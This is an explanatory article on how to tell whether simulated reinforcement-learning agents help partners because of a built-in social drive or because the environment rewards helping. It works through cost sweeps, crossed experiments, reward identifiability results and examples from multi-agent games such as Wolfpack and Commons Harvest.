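# Telling innate social drives apart from environment payoffs in simulated agents

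## What a simulated test of a social instinct is meant to show

Social instincts are inborn dispositions to respond to how others are doing and what they think. In people, they underlie compassion, friendship and the wish for approval. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hope to build such instincts into machines. To test one, they can program it into a learning agent, put the agent in a simulated world with other agents, and watch how it treats them.

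The simplest worlds of this kind are gridworlds, boards of square tiles on which agents move one step at a time. Suppose that two agents share a board with some food and a few predators, and that after long training one agent regularly brings food to the other. The designer had given this agent a reward for every drop in its partner's hunger, which may explain the feeding. But a well-fed partner also helps drive predators away, so an agent without that reward could have learned to feed its partner for its own safety. The two kinds of agent would look the same on the screen, and the test succeeds only if the designer can tell which one is on the board.

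### Reward, return and learned value

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. At each time step, the agent observes the current state of the world, picks an action, and receives a reward. The usual formal description is a Markov decision process. Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that determines the next state from the current state and action, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state-action pair.

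The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a meal worth 10 points counts as 10 if it comes at once and as 7.29 if it comes three steps later. An agent with γ near 0 considers little beyond the next reward. With γ near 1, a favour that a partner repays much later can still affect the agent's decision.

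Since an agent rarely knows what lies ahead, many learning methods also give it a value function, an estimate learned from experience of the return that usually follows each state. If food has often appeared after a lamp went on, the lit lamp acquires a high value, and the agent will work to get it lit even though the reward function doesn't mention lamps. A partner's full stomach can acquire value in the same way.

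The reward function is a small piece of code with large effects. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, gives an example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). The game-playing program AlphaZero gets +1 for a win and –1 for a loss, and learns to be extremely good at winning. If the two signs are swapped, the same program learns to be extremely good at losing, which in Othello amounts to mastering a different game.

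### Drives, habits and evolutionary reasons

People use the word "motive" for several things that a test has to distinguish. An innate drive, such as hunger or pain, is a part of the reward function that a designer or evolution fixes before the agent learns anything. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, uses the term only for circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and guesses that humans have dozens of them. A social drive is an innate drive that responds to another agent's state or attitude, such as a reward when a partner's hunger falls.

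A learned habit can produce the same conduct without a social drive. Byrnes describes how people acquire what *Social drives 1* calls desires. When a concept is active just before a reward, it comes to seem good as an end in itself. Someone can then want a nap, or world peace, without working out each time what reward it will bring. In the same way, an agent that has often been safe after its partner ate may come to value the partner's meals. It need not calculate anything about predators when it chooses, so a designer who inspects the value function would find a high value on "partner fed" and could easily mistake it for the effect of a social drive. A learned desire differs from a social drive in what keeps the value high. On Byrnes's account, a desire persists only while it matches a lasting pattern in the reward function, and the learner drops it once it stops predicting reward.

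Biologists distinguish proximate causes, the mechanisms at work in an animal now, from ultimate causes, the reasons natural selection favoured those mechanisms. The proximate cause of a bird feeding its chicks is that their open beaks trigger feeding. The ultimate cause is that birds that responded this way left more descendants. Feeding the chicks benefits the parent's genes, but that doesn't mean the parent is calculating the benefit. The same distinction can apply in simulations, where a designer may let populations of agents evolve and keep the reward functions of those that score best. If a reward for feeding others survives that selection, the environment's payoffs are its ultimate cause, but an agent that inherits it still has a real social drive. A test of the agent on the board is meant to find the proximate cause, the part of its reward that makes it help.

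According to the National Academies text *What proximate mechanisms underlie helping and cooperation?* (2015), chimpanzees share food with those who have groomed them, and some fish recruit partners of another species with a complementary way of hunting. Animals that bring down large prey together all benefit immediately. This kind of cooperation requires coordination, communication and a division of the spoils, but not altruism. It is still prosocial behaviour, which means any behaviour that benefits another agent, whatever its cause.

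### Byrnes's proposal

Interest in simulated social instincts owes much to a proposal by Byrnes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full breadth of human abilities. Byrnes thinks someone may build AGI on brain-like principles, and asks how its builders could make it care about people. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out random and learns during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows genetic instructions and contains the innate drives.

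One path to safe AGI, in Byrnes's view, is to have designers choose the machine's goals more or less directly. The other is to work out which circuits in the Steering Subsystem lead people to behave altruistically some of the time, and to install edited versions in the machine, preferably without spite or the lust for power. Byrnes recommends research on both. A simple formula, which Byrnes admits is somewhat oversimplified, sums up the second path:

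suitable innate social instincts + suitable life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values

Instincts and experience both shape how an animal or person turns out. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees kindly from birth, and some of those attempts have ended in severe injuries, because a loving home cannot supply instincts that the animal lacks. People who grow up in very different cultures, meanwhile, form different ideas of a good life. Engineers could not assume that a machine with human instincts would turn out like a human, because it would have no human body or childhood, and its copy of the instincts would have gaps. They would need to understand how particular instincts combine with particular experience, and a simulation might provide that kind of knowledge. Byrnes hopes that tests in a closed environment will add evidence, but doubts that they could establish safety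 on their own.

How much of the neuroscience will hold up is uncertain. Byrnes calls the two-part picture of the brain "rock-solid in my mind" but describes the specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". Even the claim that brains do reinforcement learning is controversial among neuroscientists. Byrnes thinks this is partly because some define the term more broadly than others. A revised version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) still has "a sketch" in its subtitle.

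### Why some drives would have to respond to beliefs

Byrnes thinks that human social drives respond to what a person believes about others. This goes further than the obvious way to program a social drive, which is to reward an agent when another agent visibly does well. For example, someone may realise an hour after a confusing conversation that an important person was complimenting them, and feel pleasure at that moment, although nobody present has done anything. *Social drives 1* calls this Approval Reward and distinguishes it from Sympathy Reward, the pleasure or displeasure of thinking that a friend is happy or suffering. Sympathy Reward can also arise when the friend is far away.

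Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why such rewards are needed. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in plain view and connect it to a bad feeling, but they can't do this for a spider that the person only has reason to think is nearby, because no fixed pattern in the senses marks that situation. If only the visible spider caused punishment, a learner might at first avoid hidden spiders as well, because they bring similar thoughts to mind. But it would then learn that the punishment stops when it shuts its eyes, and would soon treat hidden spiders as harmless. To keep the avoidance in place, the brain has to extend the punishment to the spider that the person only believes in. The same argument applies to a suffering friend, because a drive that responded only to visible distress would teach the agent to look away.

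Rewards that depend on beliefs do not remove that temptation altogether. A person can escape the discomfort of sympathy by thinking about something else, coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, or deciding that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes counts all three among the effects of Sympathy Reward. An agent may therefore have a social drive and still fail to help, so not helping in a simulation is weak evidence that the drive is missing.

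It is still unclear how an inborn circuit could respond to a belief. The cortex learns unlabelled patterns, and genes cannot specify in advance which pattern will come to mean that a friend is sad. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He hypothesizes that crude inborn detectors for faces, voices and gait switch on a signal that another human is present, and that a learned predictor then allows the same signal to switch on when the other person only comes to mind. In this hypothesis, the signal draws attention away from the body's own sensations for a fraction of a second, and the Steering Subsystem treats any feeling the cortex generates during that time as the other person's.

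Most gridworlds avoid this problem because the program stores the partner's hunger as a labelled number, which the designer can connect directly to the reward. Such an experiment can show whether a reward for a partner's welfare leads to help, but not whether a brain-like learner could compute that reward from its own unlabelled concepts. A commenter on *Building AI safety benchmark environments* made the related objection that gridworlds present the high-level objects agents are supposed to value but omit the low-level structure from which real learners form and generalise their values. Roland Pihlakas agreed that some complexity is needed, but warned that when an agent fails in a rich world, the researcher may be unable to tell whether it could not perceive what mattered or was unsuited to alignment by its design. Pihlakas prefers to start small and add complexity gradually.

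### The aintelope project

In 2022 three people from the effective altruism community in Hamburg took up Byrnes's call for research and announced *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"*. They had programmed a toy world and a simple learning agent, and had collected more than sixty candidate instincts from neuroscience and other fields. They wanted to find out whether a few instincts could shape complex behaviour in a single agent, and whether agents with instincts would train faster than agents without them. They planned to study groups of agents and prosocial behaviour later. They wrote that the agents would ideally show behaviour consistent with values such as altruism or honesty. However, an agent that feeds its partner in return for protection from predators also shows behaviour consistent with altruism. The announcement described a comparison with agents without instincts only for training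 time, not for kindness.

By February 2024 the group had founded a nonprofit company. Its *aintelope project update* reports work on a savanna environment and on agents with several instincts. At a programming session in April 2023, the team had also planned to split the reward mechanism into modules, which would help anyone who wants to switch off one drive without changing the others. The update contains no results on prosocial instincts.

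The closest later work is a set of gridworld benchmarks by Pihlakas and Pyykkö, both of whom had joined aintelope. Part of the funding came through the company, and the code was developed from aintelope's own. Their "Food Sharing" world has a five-by-five open area with a single food tile that never runs out, but only one agent can eat from it at a time. An agent earns a cooperation score whenever the other one eats. It also earns points for eating and loses points for hunger and movement. Because the designers fixed the cooperation score in advance and tied it to another agent's eating, it works as a very simple social drive.

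Results in the November 2025 version show that poor performance is weak evidence about an agent's motives. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard learning algorithms for about a million steps per trial, over 100 trials. When the layout of the board changed between episodes, the trained agents averaged between –81.79 and –90.08 points, no better or only slightly better than the –87.45 of an agent that moved at random. A set of handwritten rules reached 41.50. With one fixed layout, the best learners reached around –4. These totals combine cooperation with food, hunger and movement, so they do not measure sharing alone. Still, the trained agents were rewarded for each other's meals in every run, and on changing boards they seem to have lacked the skill to act on that reward. The comparisons cover different algorithms and layouts, but no learner was trained with the cooperation score switched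 off, so they cannot show what that score contributed.

Aintelope has since turned to a different problem. Its founder, Gunnar Zarncke, published *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), which presents a method for finding agents in unlabelled data, and Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke* page lists the same topic as the project for 2026. Zarncke warns there that observers may see intent "where there's only coupling", and in early trials of the method, the algorithm soon merged simulated agents into one when they shared resources. On the funding site Manifund, the company still describes its work as reverse-engineering the motivations of human and multi-agent systems. None of these publications reports an experiment that isolates the effect of a social drive on how agents treat each other.

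### The confound

A confound is a second cause that varies along with the one under test, so an experimenter cannot tell which one produced the result. Here the second cause is the environment payoff, the reward that the world gives an agent for its own results, such as food, points or survival. Helping can raise the helper's own payoff later, as when a well-fed partner drives off predators, and an agent that maximises its return will learn to help for that reason alone. If the designer also gives the agent a social drive, both causes lead to the same behaviour, and watching the agent feed its partner cannot show which is responsible. The natural comparison is a selfish baseline, an agent trained in the same world without the social drive. If the baseline feeds its partner just as often, the feeding is not evidence that the drive works.

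The distinction would matter less if agents stayed in the environments they were trained in. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning after it leaves. Byrnes compares its programmers, who can choose its training environment but not the real world, to parents, who can shape a child's behaviour at home but have much less influence once the child is an adult in a distant city. Over a long enough time, Byrnes argues, the agent will settle into whatever habits suit its reward function and its actual surroundings. Byrnes treats this as a starting point, and adds that early experience could still matter if the AGI took irreversible actions soon after its release or altered itself in ways that locked in its early desires. It is disputed whether an agent that learned kindness because its environment rewarded it can stay kind once those rewards are gone.

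The practical difference for the agent on the board appears when the predators are gone. If it fed its partner only for protection, each meal it gives away now leaves it with less food and nothing in return, so reward favors stopping if the agent keeps learning. If it has a working social drive, the fall in its partner's hunger still brings reward. A designer who saw only the training world, with its predators, would have no basis for predicting either outcome.

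## Why one environment cannot separate a drive from a payoff

When the agent on the board hands over its food, it loses something, its partner benefits, and it may get something back later. Writing these three effects as a formula shows why a researcher who watches only one board cannot tell what makes the agent help, and which changes to the board would make it possible to tell.

### The condition for a single act of help

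Let c be what the agent loses by giving its food away and b what the partner gains, both in the same points as the reward. Some of that gain may return to the agent, for example because the fed partner drives off a predator. If the returning share is w, the agent can expect wb in environment payoff. If the designer has also installed a social drive with weight λ, the agent receives a further λb because its partner is better off. Helping therefore changes the agent's return by

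wb + λb − c

and an agent that maximises its return helps when

(w + λ)b > c.

The share w already includes the discount for delay. Suppose the fed partner saves the agent 2 points of damage three steps later. With γ = 0.9, those points count as 2 × 0.729, or about 1.46, when the agent decides. If the meal was worth 3 points to the partner, w is about 0.49. An agent with a lower γ would have a smaller w on the same board.

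Because w and λ enter the condition only as a sum, agents with different values of λ can make identical choices. A selfish agent on a board with w = 0.5 behaves like an agent with λ = 0.5 on a board that returns nothing. An observer who sees either agent help when b = 3 and c = 1 learns that w + λ > 1/3. Watching a thousand more meals on the same board would only confirm this inequality, and the observer would have to know w to conclude anything about λ.

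The condition assumes that help is a single act whose consequences the agent knows, and that the drive grows in proportion to b. It also ignores any points the partner loses by returning the help. If the partner loses k points by chasing off a predator, an agent with a social drive would count that loss too, and helping would be worth wb + λ(b − k) − c. With b = 3, k = 1 and λ = 0.2, the drive adds 0.4 instead of 0.6, so it would count for less on a board with predators than on one without them. In that case, w and λ could no longer be added into a single multiplier of b. Setting k to zero is reasonable for a first calculation, but a researcher who compares numbers across boards should check how large k is.

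### Measuring the drive by raising the cost

If b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.5, a selfish agent gives up 1 and gets back 1.5 by helping, so it helps even without a social drive.

To rule this out, the designer can remove the predators, which brings w down to 0. An agent with λ = 0.2 then gains only 0.6 from helping and loses c = 1, so it keeps its food just as a selfish agent would. The drive works but is too weak to outweigh the loss, so concluding that it does nothing would be a false negative. If the designer cuts c to 0.5, only the agent with the drive helps.

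Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) analyse a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same numbers in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. A player gains 1 point by defecting and gives the opponent 3 by cooperating. The players agree in advance to exchange a fixed fraction of their rewards. If each keeps less than three quarters of its own, cooperating is the better choice whatever the opponent does. A player who keeps three quarters and receives a quarter of the opponent's reward weighs the opponent's points one third as heavily as its own. One third is c/b, the value that λ has to exceed when w = 0. The exchange moves points between players, whereas a social drive adds reward inside one agent, but both lead to the same choice between helping and not helping.

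The designer can turn this yes-or-no test into a measurement by raising the cost c in steps until the agent stops helping, which happens at c = (w + λ)b. If w = 0, b = 3 and the agent stops at c = 0.6, then λ is 0.2. When some payoff remains, the designer can repeat the sweep on a selfish baseline agent and compare the two stopping points. With w = 0.5 and b = 3, the selfish agent stops at c = 1.5 and the agent with the drive at c = 2.1. The difference of 0.6 is λb, so λ is again 0.2. This subtraction works only if w is the same for both agents, which it may not be, since a partner that is also learning could come to treat a generous agent differently.

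A drive's effective weight is worth measuring because it can differ from the weight the designer typed into the program. A drive that depends on a learned guess about the partner's feelings can misfire, and a designer can write a drive in a form that nearly cancels itself out, as a later example will show. In populations that evolve, nobody chose the weight.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a mathematical version of the sweep. It divides a person's reward into an intrinsic part, which is the same in every task, and a task part, which the experimenter knows and can change. In each state of its test world, a person can either stay for good or leave for a neutral state worth 0. If the person stays, the two parts add up to at least zero, and if the person leaves, they add up to at most zero. By adjusting the task part after each choice, the experimenter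 can halve the range of possible values for the intrinsic part. Locating a λb between 0 and 3 to within 0.01 might take 300 tests if the task part changed by 0.01 at a time, but halving the range takes nine. The test world also has no later consequences that could reward a choice, so w is zero by construction.

### Crossing the drive with the payoff

A two-by-two experiment trains agents in all four combinations of drive on or off and payoff on or off. With b = 3 and c = 0.5, the condition predicts these net gains from helping:

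| | Payoff off (w = 0) | Payoff on (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive off (λ = 0) | −0.5, does not help | 1.0, helps |
| Drive on (λ = 0.2) | 0.1, helps | 1.6, helps |

The drive adds 0.6 in both columns but changes behaviour only when the payoff is off, and there it accounts for all the help. With the payoff on, both agents help, so a researcher who ran only that half of the experiment would see no difference and might report that the drive had no effect.

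In general, a drive changes the agent's choice only if the cost of helping lies between wb and (w + λ)b. Below that range selfish agents help too, and above it no agent helps. In the example, the range runs from 0 to 0.6 without the payoff and from 1.5 to 2.1 with it, so at a cost of 2 the drive would make a difference only on the board with the payoff. Removing the payoff is useful mainly because the designer then knows that the range starts at zero, and can look for the drive by starting with a very low cost.

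### Varying the drive and taking it away

A designer can run a dose-response test by raising λ in small steps, rather than just switching the drive on and off, and recording how often the agents help at each step. Helping should begin when λ passes c/b − w. With no payoff, this threshold is about 0.17 at a cost of 0.5 and 0.33 at a cost of 1. If the threshold shifts with the cost as predicted, chance is a much less likely explanation than it would be for a single difference between on and off. With a payoff of w = 0.5, both thresholds fall below zero, so the agents help even when λ is zero. Full helping at every value of λ therefore suggests that the environment's payoff is producing the behavior.

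Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, ran a similar test with learning agents. In the game Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties, and not at all once it is bare. The researchers first trained each agent on its own rewards, then made the agents exchange a growing share of them. The group collected an average of 295 points when each agent's own points counted three times as much as any other agent's, and 540 when they counted two and a half times as much. So the agents began to spare the apples when another agent's points counted somewhere between a third and two fifths as much as their own. In another game, Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, the threshold was between two fifths and a half.

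These thresholds depended partly on the agents' history. Agents that had only practised alone also learned to cooperate at a somewhat lower weight, though more slowly. The researchers had started the main test with agents that had selfish habits, to check that the incentive was strong enough to overcome them.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, reward sharing slightly lowered the group's total instead of raising it. A red mushroom gives its eater 1 point, while a green one gives 2 points split among all five players, so the eater gets only 0.4. Sharing did not help, though it should make green mushrooms more attractive, because green is already the better choice even for a selfish agent. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green also gets points when the others later eat the extra green mushrooms.

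The selfish agents did not always discover this. When the researchers trained five agents together from scratch with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning algorithm, the agents ate red almost exclusively. They learned the value of green only when training began with one player and added the others gradually. A researcher who had trained the baseline from scratch would have seen that selfish agents did not help, and could have concluded that the game did not reward helping. If a social drive then led agents to eat green, it might only have helped them find a payoff that already existed.

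Removing the drive before training gives the selfish baseline, while removing it after training tests whether the help continues without it. The agent has to keep learning during the second test. Many trained policies choose actions without using the reward function, so deleting the drive would not change their behavior if learning had also stopped.

Even an agent that keeps learning may go on helping for a while out of habit. Suppose an agent has learned to value a gift at 0.1, the figure in the table for the drive without the payoff. Once the drive is removed, each gift gives the agent a reward of -0.5. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, the estimate falls to 0.04 after one gift and just below zero after the second, and the agent stops. A slower learner, or one that had gained more from helping, would take longer. Help that continues long after the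 drive is removed suggests a payoff. If agents trained without the drive never helped, the drive may have led the others to that payoff.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The problem of w and λ is a small case of a general one. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In an early paper on the subject, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. The theorem behind this, as restated by Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

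(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of every state, P_π and P_a are matrices of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected sum of discounted rewards from each state under the policy. The condition means that the agent cannot do better by taking some other action first and then returning to its policy. Many choices of R meet this condition. Zero reward in every state always does, because then no action is better than any other.

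Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why the reward stays uncertain. The first is that some reward functions differ only in their units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so no experiment can tell them apart, and there is no need to. The second is that some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in others. Confusing a drive with a payoff is a mistake of this second kind, which further experiments can correct.

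Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of candidates for agents whose choices are partly random. Such an agent receives a small bonus for keeping its options open, so it picks better actions more often but never exclusively. For any policy π, and for any values v that an observer cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward function f produces both:

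f(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, E is an average over what may happen next, and τ measures how random the agent is. On a board with 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 rewards to find, but the policy gives only 400 independent numbers, so 100 numbers remain free, one for each state.

Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones, and the agent on the board presents the same difficulty. An observer can learn a little more if the agent is partly random. Such an agent helps more often the further (w + λ)b rises above c, so the observer can infer the size of w + λ from how often it helps, but not how much of that sum is λ.

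### A drive that cancels itself out

Some changes to a reward function never change the best policy, whatever the environment. As Cao and colleagues recount, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to construct them. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. The agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Over a long run, the added terms all cancel except the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot change. Designers use this method, called potential-based shaping, to speed up learning.

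A social drive can take this form by accident. Suppose the agent gains a point for each point its partner's hunger falls and loses one for each point it rises. A meal lowers the partner's hunger by 3, and ten steps later the hunger has returned. The agent gains 3 points now and loses 3 later, but with γ = 0.99 the later loss is discounted to 2.71. The meal is worth only 0.29 to the agent, so a drive with a typed weight of 1 has an effective λ of about 0.1. If the designer also multiplies the new hunger level by γ before subtracting it from the old one, the reward becomes exactly potential-based. The meal is then worth nothing, and an ideal learner would behave as if it had no drive.

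Rewarding only decreases in the partner's hunger would prevent the cancellation, but the agent could then gain reward by taking its partner's food and giving it back. Subtracting points at every step in proportion to the partner's hunger is safer. The agent then scores higher the longer its partner stays fed, and gains nothing by making the partner hungry first.

A drive that cancels in the long run can still affect training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given such a drive, in the form of potential-based rewards, makes the same updates as one that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. Agents might therefore share food early on and stop as they learn more, and a researcher who ended the experiment too soon could mistake this early effect for a lasting one.

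### What a second environment adds

A second environment adds a second equation. Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors or live in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The two situations must differ in a way that prevents one set of future values from matching another. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) later gave a necessary and sufficient condition for this.

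The earlier example shows how this works with discounting. The partner's protection is worth 2 points and comes after three steps, and the drive pays 0.6 at once. At γ = 0.9, the agent should keep helping up to a cost of 2.06. At γ = 0.5, the protection counts for only 0.25, and the limit drops to 0.85. If a researcher knows the delay but neither the protection's value p nor the drive's contribution d, the two limits give

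0.729p + d = 2.06 and 0.125p + d = 0.85.

The solution is p = 2 and d = 0.6. At γ = 0.5, a selfish agent would already have stopped helping if helping reduced its reward by 0.5. The method depends on the drive giving its reward immediately. A very impatient agent may also be unable to learn other things it needs, such as how to reach the food.

Telling a drive from a payoff also requires the right discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a toy problem with two demonstrators whose discount factors were unknown. Every pair of guessed discount factors had a reward function that reproduced the observed behaviour, but about 40 per cent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. Unlike a biologist studying an animal, the designer of a simulation can look up the discount factors.

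Changing the layout of a world can have the same effect as changing the discount factor. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or also a square y along the way. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that it values y too. In another maze, the agent settles for y because x is at least eleven steps away. Amin and Singh also tested the idea on ten-by-ten mazes where the best square was worth 10 points. Even the most accurate single-maze method misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points on average.

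Experimenters rarely have unlimited mazes or demonstrations, so the choice of environments matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks the environment that should reveal most about what is still unknown. In a set of 100 random mazes, the method needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of cycling through the mazes with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes with every goal walled off. In an open layout of this kind, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach. A board where the partner cannot repay anything is useful for a similar reason, because any help that remains needs an explanation other than repayment.

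Villin and colleagues also proved that more demonstrations reduce only part of the error, because the rest concerns aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. If fed partners drive off predators to the same extent on every board in a study, adding more such boards will not separate λ from w.

### Learners that fall short of the best policy

These results assume a particular relation between reward and behaviour. Amin, Jiang and Singh assume that the person acts optimally. Cao and colleagues allow randomness, but only of one specific kind and in a known amount. Villin and colleagues found that their guarantees still hold for imperfect demonstrators, with an added error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short.

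Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume people are indifferent to risk and discount the future at a constant rate, although behavioural research contradicts both assumptions. A researcher cannot solve this problem simply by learning the reward and the person's habits of choice from the same data. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner which prefers the simplest joint explanation always has degenerate solutions available. In an extreme case, an agent that feeds its partner could be a competent helper, or it could want the partner to starve and consistently choose the wrong action.

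Simulated learners may also fall short because they stop training too early or miss a reward that comes long after the action that earned it, as the mushroom eaters did. When several agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing as the others learn. Anyone using a formula that assumed optimal play would mistake the poor scores of the food-sharing agents described earlier for a lack of motive.

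The reward function may not stay fixed either. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulated creatures that adjusted their reward weights through experience and passed the adjusted weights on to their offspring. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its initial rewards had encouraged. If λ could change in this way, a world where helping brought a payoff might gradually strengthen the drive, even while a cost sweep was measuring it.

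A designer can at least test whether an agent can learn to help. On the board without predators, the designer gives a selfish agent 0.6 points for each meal it hands over, the same amount the drive would supply, and still deducts 0.5 points for giving the meal away. If this agent doesn't learn to feed its partner either, the obstacle is the board or the learning algorithm, and the same failure in an agent with the drive is not evidence about whether the drive works.

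## How an environment pays a selfish agent to help

The share w of a partner's gain that returns to the helper can depend on almost any part of a simulated world, including the scoring rules and, less obviously, how often agents meet, what happens when one dies, and which ones leave offspring. A designer can therefore reward helping without intending to.

### Team rewards and bonuses for joint captures

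The most direct incentive is a team reward, which gives every agent the sum of all the agents' points. If the sum includes losses as well as gains, a selfish agent benefits from any act that gives its partner more points than the agent itself loses, so w is 1. An observer would see food go to whichever agent needed it most and could easily mistake this for concern.

In many simulations, agents share rewards but not the penalties for effort. Suppose that several predators split each prey equally, but each loses points for its own running. A predator that runs loses 1 point and adds 3 points to the group's catch. In a pair, it gets back 1.5 points, so it should run. In a group of four, it gets back only 0.75 points, so it does better by letting the others run, which economists call free riding.

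In *Sharing is Not Needed*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues trained groups of predators to hunt a single prey and concluded that shared rewards were neither necessary nor sufficient for coordinated hunting. A later version, *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022), reports that selfish predators coordinated robustly, while predators with shared rewards suffered from free riding and stopped improving at a small group size. The coordination under shared rewards was also not a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Agents in a simulation may therefore still have a strong incentive to hunt together after the team reward is removed.

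Sharing rewards may matter more in other environments. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, whether predators collaborated depended on how well a predator could hunt alone and whether they shared the reward. They learned to collaborate only by trial and error, with no built-in ability to reason about each other's minds.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues varied how much an environment rewards agents for cooperating. In their game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey around a gridworld. When one wolf touches the prey, it receives r_lone if the other is outside a set distance, called the capture radius. If the other is inside the radius, each wolf receives r_team. The researchers set r_team higher than r_lone, reasoning that two wolves can better protect a carcass from scavengers.

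The average number of wolves present at a capture rose with the bonus and with the radius. Part of the increase with radius may be because a larger radius also includes wolves that happen to be nearby. But the wolves did learn to hunt together, in two ways. Some found each other first and then went after the prey. In other cases, a wolf found the prey and waited for its companion before capturing it.

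If r_team is twice r_lone and γ is 0.99, the researchers' default, a selfish wolf gains by waiting up to 68 steps, provided that the prey cannot escape and the wolf has nothing else to hunt in the meantime. An observer could mistake that wait for generosity, even though the calculation does not include the companion's reward.

In the same researchers' Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and each can fire a beam that removes the other for a while after two hits. Hitting the other agent earns no points directly. Agents trained with scarce apples and long removals fired often, while those trained with plentiful apples or short removals were less aggressive. A designer can make agents more peaceful by making the apples grow back quickly, because an agent with more apples available than it can collect gains nothing by removing a competitor.

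Except where apples were very abundant, a higher γ made agents more aggressive in Gathering, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Caring more about the future therefore raises w in some worlds, but makes harming other agents more profitable in others. Agents with a higher γ also hunted alone more often in Wolfpack.

### Repeated meetings and reputation

A designer who lets the same agents meet again and again creates a payoff even if no rule mentions teamwork. Suppose that in each round an agent can pay c to give its partner b, and that both agents follow the same policy of helping until the other fails to help, and never again after that. An agent that keeps helping gains b − c in every round, for a total return of (b − c)/(1 − γ). If it withholds help once, it gains b in that round and nothing afterwards. Helping is better when

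γb > c,

so γ plays the part of w. With b = 3 and c = 1, any γ above one third is enough. Someone who watched one round would see an agent give up a point for another's benefit.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived this threshold for agents that learn from their own rewards. They also examined a more forgiving policy, which goes back to helping after a round in which neither agent helped. Because the penalty for withholding help then lasts only one round, γ has to exceed c/(b − c), or one half in the example. In simulation, agents reliably learned only the forgiving policy. The unforgiving one became unstable when γ was high and the agents rarely tried random actions.

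Reputation can still make helping worthwhile for agents that seldom meet the same partner twice. If others see an agent's reputation with probability q and refuse to help when it is bad, Geng and colleagues' condition for helping becomes γqb > c. At γ = 0.9, with b and c as before, helping benefits the agent only if others know its reputation more than about 37 per cent of the time.

That result assumed a population that already refused to help agents with a bad reputation. Agents that have to learn this for themselves are harder to predict. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) paired 500 selfish learners at random and let them see each other's reputations. The learners learned to cooperate under two of the rules tested for assigning reputations. One of these, Stern Judging, gives a good reputation to agents that help those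 with a good reputation or refuse to help those with a bad one, and a bad reputation to everyone else. Cooperation collapsed under the other rules, including one that simply gives helpers a good reputation and non-helpers a bad one.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which learners with public reputations did not cooperate until the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an "introspective" bonus. Chiva Gil attributes such failures to cooperate partly to the choice of algorithm and to how the agents represent their situation.

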